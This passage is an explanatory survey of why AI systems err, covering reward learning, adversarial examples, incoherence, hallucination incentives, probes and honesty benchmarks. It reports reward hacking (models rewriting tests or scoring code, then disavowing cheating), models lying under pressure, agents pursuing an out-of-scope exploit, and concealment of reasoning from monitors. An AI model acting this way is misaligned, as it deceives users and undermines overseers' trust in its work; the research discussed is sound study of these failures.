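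Textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and theorems guarantee this result for certain methods. Turner replied that the guarantees rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying out every option. People don't travel across the world for cocaine merely because it would be highly rewarding. He also rejected the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that aim at reward, because whatever reliably goes along with reward is selected just as strongly. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food, friends and children than about the number of copies of their genes.

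The coin experiment fits this account well. Reward strengthened the agent's tendency to run right, and it ran right whether or not there was a reward at the end. It made a large error in the new levels when judged by the written objective. But if its own aim was to go right, it made hardly any error, and on Hume's view such an aim can't be false.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his claim to *policy gradient* methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without learning a model of the world. He also acknowledged in the essay that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model's training text already includes a great deal about rewards and machines that seek them, so further training could strengthen an idea of reward that the model already has.

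Specification gaming by language models doesn't refute him, however. A model can write the expected answers into its program so that the program passes the tests without doing the work. This is an unintended way to complete the task as tested, and the model needn't care about the reward signal to do it. An agent that cared about the signal for its own sake would be willing to leave the tests alone and change the number that training recorded. The two motives often lead to the same action, and developers who saw only the passing tests couldn't tell which they had trained.

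Perhaps the essay's most useful lesson is that we shouldn't assume a trained system aims at its written objective. Researchers have to find out by experiment what it aims at, if anything.

### Image classifiers that use patterns people can't see

People can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a network that had labelled it correctly now labels it a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the network is often responding to patterns that do predict the label. Researchers had usually seen the mislabelling as a bug, a quirk of the network that has nothing to do with real cats and dogs.

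"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture into a number. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is *useful* when y × f is positive on average. It is *robust* if it stays useful even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose a classifier could rely on either of two features, each of which gives +1 or −1.

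| Feature | Right on ordinary photos | Average of y × f | Average after the worst small change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the ears | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faint texture in the fur | 95% | 0.9 | −1 |

Developers normally train a classifier to be as accurate as possible on ordinary photos, so it should rely on the texture, which is right 5 percentage points more often than the ears. Nothing in its training indicates that people look at the ears. An opponent who can reverse the texture without visibly changing the photo can then make the classifier wrong every time.

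To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs and picked a new label for each at random. They altered each photo slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label. To a person, the photos looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships and cats marked as trucks. They then trained a new classifier on these photos and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

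The second network, trained on the altered pictures, did well on real ones. The small changes must therefore have carried patterns that also occur in real pictures of ships, because the network could have learned nothing about real ships from meaningless noise that happened to confuse the first network. In a second experiment, the researchers built training pictures that kept only the features used by a classifier already trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a classifier that was harder to fool.

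Ilyas and colleagues conclude that this weakness is "human-centric". The written objective treats all predictive patterns alike, so relying on the texture is a mistake only for people who wanted the machine to use what they can see. That is right about the method, but an answer can still be false. If "cat" is supposed to name the animal in front of the camera, then calling an altered photo of a dog a cat is false, whatever patterns the photo contains.

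Later work has narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. Some adversarial examples evidently use predictive features and others don't. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the fragile features are, arguing that some are entangled with features people recognise.

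Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that predicting labels isn't enough to make a feature genuine, since a meaningless mark in the corner of every ship photo would also predict the label. They thought a genuine feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, such as *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. They built one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only fragile ones, trained networks on each, and measured how much of the accuracy achieved with normal pictures remained.

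| Training pictures (Tiny-ImageNet) | Learning from labels | Contrastive learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust features only | 88% | 78% |
| Fragile features only | 65% | 7% |

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" describes the fragile features as shortcuts specific to one way of training, and reports that the supposedly robust features gave little protection against stronger attacks. These findings don't overturn the 2019 result, because a shortcut that works on new photographs still lowers the error that label-based training is meant to lower. But they weaken the suggestion that the network detects something about cats that people miss.

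### Consistent and inconsistent failure

The coin agent and the image classifier both go wrong in a repeatable way, but much of people's frustration with language models comes from their unpredictable errors. In the opinion piece *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that these models' errors seem to occur at random rather than cluster around topics that are difficult for the model, and that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

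In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. If advanced systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, their errors should repeat. If they will fail as a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all, their errors should vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers split the average error into two parts:

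error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the right answer is 0 and three models answer the same question many times.

| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Incoherence |
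| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 at random | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally wrong on average but as different as possible in how they go wrong. The third is right half the time, so it is better than the first even though it is more incoherent. A model can therefore become more incoherent without getting worse.

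Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering hard science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in situations such as someone wanting to disconnect it. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

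### Longer reasoning and larger models

These models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On questions where they reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance. This could be because harder questions need more thought, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were noticeably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs in which the model took more actions.

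This is good evidence that length and inconsistency are correlated, but weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because a model may write more when it is wavering between two answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which would be surprising if length itself caused incoherence.

The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the researchers call this last trend noisy. It rose because bias shrank faster than variance. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 while variance falls from 3 to 1, the total error drops from 12 to 2, and incoherence still doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. (The Llama 3 family was an exception: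 on the hardest general knowledge questions, its incoherence did not rise with size.)

Hägele and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a setting they fully controlled. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and again bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

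Variance means something slightly different here. The networks chose each step without randomness, so the variance came from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem. A network could miss the bottom in the same way every time it started from a given point and still count as incoherent.

The study also repeats an earlier survey, in which some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by how consistently they pursue a set of goals. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less consistent. The rankings came from only 11 people and mostly reflect their impressions.

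Averaging several answers reduces the random part of an error. If a model answers +2 or −2 at random, the average of four answers has a variance of 1 instead of 4, and o4-mini's variance fell in the same way when the researchers combined up to 32 of its answers. Schneier and Sanders had recommended something similar, since a machine can be asked the same question repeatedly. But averaging doesn't change the answer of a model that always answers 2, and an agent that has deleted a file usually can't undo that and average several attempts. The study gives less support to what Schneier and Sanders said about clustering, because accuracy fell on the questions that models reasoned about longest, and these tended to be the same questions for different models.

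### What incoherence can and can't reveal about goals

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, but there are several reasons to be careful about that inference.

The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a meaningfully misspecified objective. They worry that if an objective is poor, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. For example, a perfect version of the school timetabling program that maximises test practice would choose 10 hours of practice and nothing else every time, so its error would have no variance. So the study is some reassurance about systems trained towards the right target, but not about the harm that the proxy theorems describe. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly specified objectives.

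The measure requires a known right answer. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the replies varied, but not how far the average reply was from the correct one. Many of the questions people most want answered about an AI system's goals also have no known right answer.

The incoherence measure gives odd results for software repairs. The model either passes or fails each test, and the target is a pass. If it passes a test with probability p, the formulas give an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the incoherence on that test is p. A test that the model passes nine times out of ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9. If the model always fails a test, the incoherence is 0, even if it writes a different bug each time. Across many tests, a high figure means that most failures are on tests the model can sometimes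 pass, which is useful to know but does not show that the model has no stable aim.

Even where the measure works as intended, bias is not the same as a wrong goal. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has maximum bias and no variance, most likely because it has a false belief. KataGo's failure to recognize encircled rings was consistent too, though it was playing to win. Inconsistent behavior can also serve a consistent goal. A burglar who tries a different window each night always intends to burgle, so whether the burglar looks coherent depends on which outcome an observer measures.

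The newest models that the study tested date from 2025, and more capable ones may have a different mix of errors. Repeating the measurements on newer models would show whether they do, but not why a model makes a consistent error. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 may contain no better answer, or it may contain the right one and fail to output it.

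## Experiments on whether a language model knew its answer was wrong

AI researchers want to distinguish a model that has no better answer from one that contains the right answer but outputs a wrong one, much as we distinguish a witness who misremembers a date from one who lies about it. They disagree about how to draw this distinction, and the experiments that might show which case a particular output falls under are hard to interpret.

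### Mistakes and misalignment

In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a system *aligned* if it is trying to do what its user wants, a definition he repeated in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An aligned system can still make mistakes. An assistant who books a ticket to the wrong town because she misheard the name was trying to help, so better hearing would make her more useful but not more aligned.

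To apply the definition, we have to know what a system is trying to do. Carey's faulty robot, which mistakes a loss of 50 for a gain of 54, could be trying to help but be badly wrong about what people value, or it could be pursuing something else. The definition doesn't specify how wrong a system can be about its user's wishes before it stops counting as trying to satisfy them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify harmful outputs by what the system knew. An output is a *mistake* if the system didn't know it would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and *misalignment* if the system caused such harm knowingly. For example, an AI system makes a mistake if it tells a normally funny joke about death to a user at a funeral, when nobody has told it where the user is. Suggesting glue to make cheese stick to pizza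 is also a mistake, which they attribute to a failure to recognise sarcasm.

They use "know" broadly. In their fuller definition, a system is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a *probe*, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. The funeral is an extrinsic reason because it exists only in the user's surroundings.

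Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia because its training text often said so, and a user misses an embassy appointment in Canberra. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, so under a literal reading of their definition this is misalignment, even though the model may contain no better answer. Their examples don't require the model to also contain some sign that "Sydney" is wrong. They count a program that unfairly rejects loan applications from minority groups as misaligned if part of it responds to the applicant's group, whether or not any part represents the rejections as unfair.

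The classification of the pizza case could also change. If a probe could tell the sarcastic post from serious advice, then the system already contained the information it needed, and its suggestion would seem to be misalignment rather than a mistake.

The broad definition has a practical purpose. If overseers had all the information in a system when it produced an output, including the equivalent of a person's unconscious biases, and rightly approved of the output, they would have ruled out misalignment. They could look for such problems by examining the model, but nobody could discover the funeral that way. For that purpose, it makes sense to group bad data with bad aims. But describing both as harm that the system caused "knowingly" is misleading, and the paper concedes in a footnote that its notion of knowing is very expansive.

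Under Joe Carlsmith's narrower 2025 definition, which Thorstad quotes, misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with an AI system's objectives. Bad data makes a system misaligned only if it gives the system a bad objective. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe a common and much broader use of "alignment", which they call task reliability. In that sense a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent one possible, so any false statement counts as misalignment.

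| Output | Christiano | Shah and colleagues | Carlsmith | Task reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A joke about death, when nobody mentioned the funeral | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Misaligned |
| "Sydney", learned from bad text | Mistake | Misaligned, if it causes harm | Mistake | Misaligned |
| Praise for a bad argument, given in order to please the user | Misaligned | Misaligned, if it causes harm | Misaligned | Misaligned |

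The definitions also lead to different advice. Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants reliable systems will welcome any method that reduces false statements, while one who fears that AI systems will take over may object because the method makes those systems more capable.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that outcomes alone can't show whether a system is misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. People's intentions are also vague enough that, after almost any harm, someone can say it was unintended. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. For example, if an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its action might have been perfectly aligned with what people wanted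 then. Later harm from language models should not change that verdict.

If he is right, we can't tell from a false answer alone whether a model is misaligned. Investigators need evidence about what produced the answer, and the cause may involve neither a bad aim nor hidden knowledge.

### Why a well-trained model states falsehoods

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, should be expected given how developers train and test these models.

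Their argument about pre-training begins with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can double as a classifier for this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong statements. Suppose we test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half randomly chosen wrong ones. If V is the number of valid statements, then

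error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is at the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

For example, a model may have no information about which of 365 dates is someone's birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong about all the valid statements and right about all the others, an error rate of 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. By the formula, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. This is consistent with picking a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

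The training text in this argument contains no falsehoods, so the model's errors don't come from copying false statements. The model has learned that people state birthdays and what a birthday looks like, and it imitates such statements without having learned the actual date. Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real training text to make the problem worse.

A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it imitates the training text very poorly. Ordinary pre-training should remove most of this miscalibration, because if the statements above the threshold had too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would reduce the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

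Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that appear only once

How many errors to expect depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which can be estimated with a method that goes back to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen exactly once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

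This figure is for very large amounts of text. With N training examples, the proven minimum is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, plus δ and a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, a 20% share of such facts guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but not of the plurals of nouns.

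Other errors come from a model that is badly suited to its task. An old-fashioned program that predicts each word from the previous two has only "out of" to go on when it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence about a man. It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is right, so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. Likewise, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

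It is hard to say whether V3 "knew" the answer. R1's success suggests that a model of this kind can answer wrongly because it doesn't use the spelling available to it.

### When guessing is the best answer

After pre-training, developers train models further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think falsehoods persist because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points.

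| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | **0.10** | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | **0.60** | **0.20** | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.20** | −1.00 |
| 95% | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.80** | **0.50** |

The bold figures are those where answering beats saying "I don't know", which always scores 0. Without a penalty, every guess is worth making.

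Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. Under the usual rule, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the second. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 60, but the second scores 64 − 108 = −44. Most of the second model's guesses are factually wrong, but under the usual rule guessing was the right policy for the written objective.

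Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, and even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They doubt that adding new tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing. They propose instead that existing tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. This makes t the exact point at which answering starts to pay. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

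Stating the confidence threshold matters because the right level of caution depends on the use. Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, a bold model could be better for some users and a cautious one for others. Putting the penalty in the instructions lets a single model adapt to every threshold, and testers can check whether its error rate changes as it should.

### Objections to the incentive argument

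Developers test a model after it is built, so a test affects the model only if they train it on similar scores or use them to choose between versions. The argument about scoring relies on this link, which the proof doesn't establish. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* also criticizes right-or-wrong scoring, but it attributes part of the problem to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their rankings would encourage overconfidence even if the scoring rules of every public test were changed.

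DeepSeek-V3 also guessed at Kalai's birthday after being clearly told to answer only if it knew. No test was in progress, and guessing was the wrong choice under that instruction. This doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that training leaves a habit of answering, much as Turner argued that reward strengthens behaviour without making an agent want reward. If so, stating a penalty in the instructions may not be enough, and developers would have to train models to respond to it.

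One experiment suggests that such training can work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models on questions with checkable answers and gave them some reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The incentive argument predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that scoring caused the falsehoods, since rewarding "I don't know" would presumably make any model say it more often. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for a more immediate cause by studying the mechanism inside the network that leads a model to commit to an answer when it should abstain, in ten open models from five families.

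Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out a good deal. It treats every falsehood as equally bad, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented throughout. It also can't handle questions whose meaning depends on something unstated. For example, a user who asks about phones and means landlines may get a correct answer about mobiles. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but if the search finds nothing, a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing.

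The scoring argument is also limited by its assumption that the test-taker has beliefs about how likely each answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' internal activity, and their replies to questions about their own certainty, help predict whether an answer is correct. If a model has that information and guesses anyway, it is more like a student who is bluffing than one who has forgotten the answer.

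### Looking for the right answer inside the model

A probe is the most direct way to look for such information. Researchers record the activity of a model's artificial neurons as it answers many questions, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the marks from the activity alone, and test it on new questions. If it does much better than chance, the activity contains information about whether the answers are right.

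Orgad et al. (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is correct was concentrated at the words that state the answer, and that probes detected errors better when they read the activity there. They also had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" 25 times and "Canberra" 5 times. Its usual answer is wrong, but a probe may score "Canberra" higher. The probe's choices were more accurate than the models' usual answers, with the largest gains on questions where a model had no preference for the right answer. Orgad et al. concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

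In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counting how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. They compared scores based on the model's output, such as the probability it gives each answer, with scores from a probe that reads its internal activations. The probe did about 40% better on average, in relative terms. For some questions, it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

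These results are strong for the small open models that the researchers studied. But a probe is trained on answers that people have already marked as right or wrong, so part of what looks like the model's knowledge may come from the marking. The probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany correct answers, such as whether the question is about a famous person. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of questions often did poorly on others, which is evidence against a single internal signal for truth.

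Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. A person who can't remember the capital of Australia may pick Canberra at once from a list, but we would hesitate to say she knew it all along. If a model never produces "Canberra" in 1,000 attempts, it would be strange to call its answer "Sydney" a lie. Yet a probe's success could be enough to make that answer misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition.

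### Separating honesty from accuracy

A test that only compares a model's answers with the facts can't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) measures the two separately. It contains more than a thousand scenarios that put pressure on a model to say something false. In one, the model works for the publicity team of the Fyre Festival, a notorious failed event, and is asked whether customers were cheated. The researchers also ask the model about the same facts in several ways without the pressure, and treat a consistent reply as its belief. They judge honesty by comparing the pressured statement with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

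| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | **No** |
| Sydney | Sydney | **No** | Yes |

Many of the leading models of the time contradicted the answers they gave to neutral prompts in a substantial share of scenarios, so a model's false statements don't always come from ignorance. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which suggests that greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model truthful.

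It is less clear whether all of these statements should be called lies. When the instructions cast a model as a loyal publicist, a false denial may be a performance that the person who wrote the instructions asked for, as the wrong sum in Turing's imitation game may have been. The customer who reads it is still deceived. The output is correct by the standard of what the operator wanted but wrong by the standard of what the customer wanted. Ren and colleagues' method shows that the model had the true answer available, which an ordinary accuracy test cannot show.

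### Models that disown their own methods

When a model games a task, another way to test what it knew is to ask it afterwards whether it did what the user wanted. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports such a test in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave models tasks in programming and AI research. METR says it had first tried the tasks on people and other models to make sure that the instructions were clear and to make cheating difficult.

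Some models changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer that the scorer used to check their work. When METR asked them about such strategies, the models disavowed cheating and showed they understood that the user didn't intend it. METR concluded that the models understood the task but seemed misaligned with the user's goals.

The clear instructions make it hard to explain rewriting the scoring code as a misreading. Asking a model not to game a task doesn't reliably prevent it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results in which a model gamed a task in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The rise could be chance if there were few attempts, but the request evidently didn't stop the gaming. MIRI, a research institute, has an interest in such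 findings because it wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* independently reached a similar result. It adapted earlier experiments into four scenarios, including a chess game and situations in which someone was about to shut the model down. Of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often after being told not to, and o1-preview came second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, was also the judge, so the results depend partly on how that model classifies cheating.

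These admissions do not prove that the models were thinking about the user's wishes while they cheated. A model asked about its conduct afterwards can reread what it did and judge it, as another model or a person could. For example, GPT-4o told Thorstad that hoarding keys would be a poor strategy in a game that rewards opening chests, though it had not been playing the game. A model may also give the answer it learned in training to give when someone mentions cheating.

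Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers an explanation consistent with this doubt. Its author suspects that such behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training, mostly directed at looking successful, together with motivated reasoning and made-up justifications. On this view the models are not following a plan to deceive anyone, though the author still considers the problem serious. MIRI describes a seemingly harmless habit that models acquired this way at OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more and more. Explaining this doesn't require assuming that the models wanted to talk about goblins or knew that they shouldn't.

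### What probes and self-reports can establish

A model's written reasoning is better evidence than a later admission, because it comes before the act. In the 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI, one agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but that its peers were doing it and the task was impossible, and concluded that they should continue. Großmann quotes this from METR's investigation. If this reasoning guided what the agent did next, ignorance can't explain the choice, because the agent had already written that the exploit was out of scope.

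A model's written reasoning may not record everything that affects its output. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. This supports monitoring written reasoning for complicated schemes, which a model probably can't carry out without reasoning in writing. The result is less reassuring about simple schemes, since a model that has learned to flatter its user can do so without mentioning it. Großmann notes that training a model to avoid alarming a monitor may also teach it to conceal its reasoning.

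Probes can detect some information that a model's written output leaves out, but finding information in a network doesn't show that the network used it. To test that, researchers can change the activity that the probe measures and see whether the answer changes. If strengthening the pattern for "this answer is wrong" makes a model switch from "Sydney" to "Canberra" or "I don't know" when asked for Australia's capital, the pattern has some influence on its answer. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found information that plays no part in answering. Researchers also need to compare any switch with the effects of other changes of similar size, because disturbing a network at random can alter its answers too.

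Evidence from several methods that agree is more convincing than evidence from any one of them. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" whenever the question is neutral and switches to "Sydney" only when a user insists on it, and a probe trained on other subjects marks "Sydney" as false. Ignorance would then be a poor explanation for the wrong answer. But the model might be aiming to please the user, or it might only have learned to repeat what users say. Evidence can therefore settle what a model knew without settling what it was trying to do, and Christiano's and Carlsmith's definitions both depend on what it was trying to do.

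## Case reports of machine error from hardware, courts and AI evaluation

Case reports are weaker evidence than experiments, but they include failures that no experimenter would have thought to set up. Experimenters can ask a model the same question under different conditions and compare the answers. People who investigate a real failure usually have one event, some records and accounts from those involved, who may have money or a reputation at stake.

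### A division table with missing entries

In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The best-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The answer is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374. The introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* checks both answers by multiplying them by 3,145,727. The right answer comes within 0.2 of 4,195,835, while the Pentium's falls short by about 250.

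The chip divided much as people do long division, but in base 4. At each step, it used the first few digits of the divisor and of the amount still to be divided to look up the next digit of the answer in a table, then subtracted that digit times the divisor. A few entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. When the chip read one of these, it subtracted nothing, which left a remainder too large for the later steps to correct.

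The error was rare. Coe and Tang (1995), in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, proved that a divisor can cause it only if the divisor's sixth to eleventh binary digits are all 1. Only one in 64 randomly chosen divisors meets this condition, and meeting it doesn't guarantee an error. The divisor 3,145,727 meets it, because in binary it is 10 followed by twenty 1s.

These chips all had the same table, and each did what it was built to do. Their answers were still wrong by the rules of arithmetic, which Intel had meant the chips to follow.

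People still disagree about how the gaps got into the table. Intel said in 1994 that an error in a script had left out five entries. Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) examines the chip's circuitry and counts 16 missing entries, of which only five cause wrong answers. Shirriff blames a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. In Reason's terms, Intel described a slip, because the engineers worked out the right table but failed to copy it correctly, whereas Shirriff describes a mistake, because they faithfully copied a table they had worked out wrongly. The circuitry is better evidence of which entries are missing than of why they are missing, but 16 gaps are hard to reconcile with a script that dropped five.

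Edelman, who analysed the mathematics of the Pentium flaw, described two methods that might have revealed it to Intel. A tester by William Kahan picks numbers on and near the boundaries where the table's answer changes, which are much more likely than random numbers to expose a fault. A method by Randal Bryant checks whether the remainders stay within the range that the table can handle, though Edelman wasn't sure that it would work directly on the Pentium. He also warned against concluding that this way of dividing is too complicated to test and shouldn't be used.

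Intel called the flaw "an extremely minor technical problem" and at first wanted to replace chips only for customers who needed accurate division. It was judging the flaw by users' needs rather than by whether the arithmetic was correct, and for most users that judgement may have been right. But customers had bought a chip that was supposed to divide correctly, and after weeks of bad publicity Intel agreed to replace all the flawed chips, at a cost of $475 million.

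### Three bugs in the service behind Claude

A language model has no table of right answers to check its output against, so a fault in the systems that run it can be much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded answers from its model Claude between August and early September 2025.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put odd characters or broken code into some outputs. The third made the system select worse responses more often than it should have.

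The last of these bears on whether a model "knew" the right answer. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate step then picks one of the most likely. According to the timeline on FAUN.dev, a compiler had wrongly translated a fast, approximate version of this step for Google's chips. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 15%, and the faulty step drops "Canberra" from the list. The user reads "Sydney", although the network gave the right answer the higher probability and the error involved no aim to mislead. A researcher who saw only the output could easily mistake this error for ignorance, and one who also probed the network's internal activations could mistake it for dishonesty.

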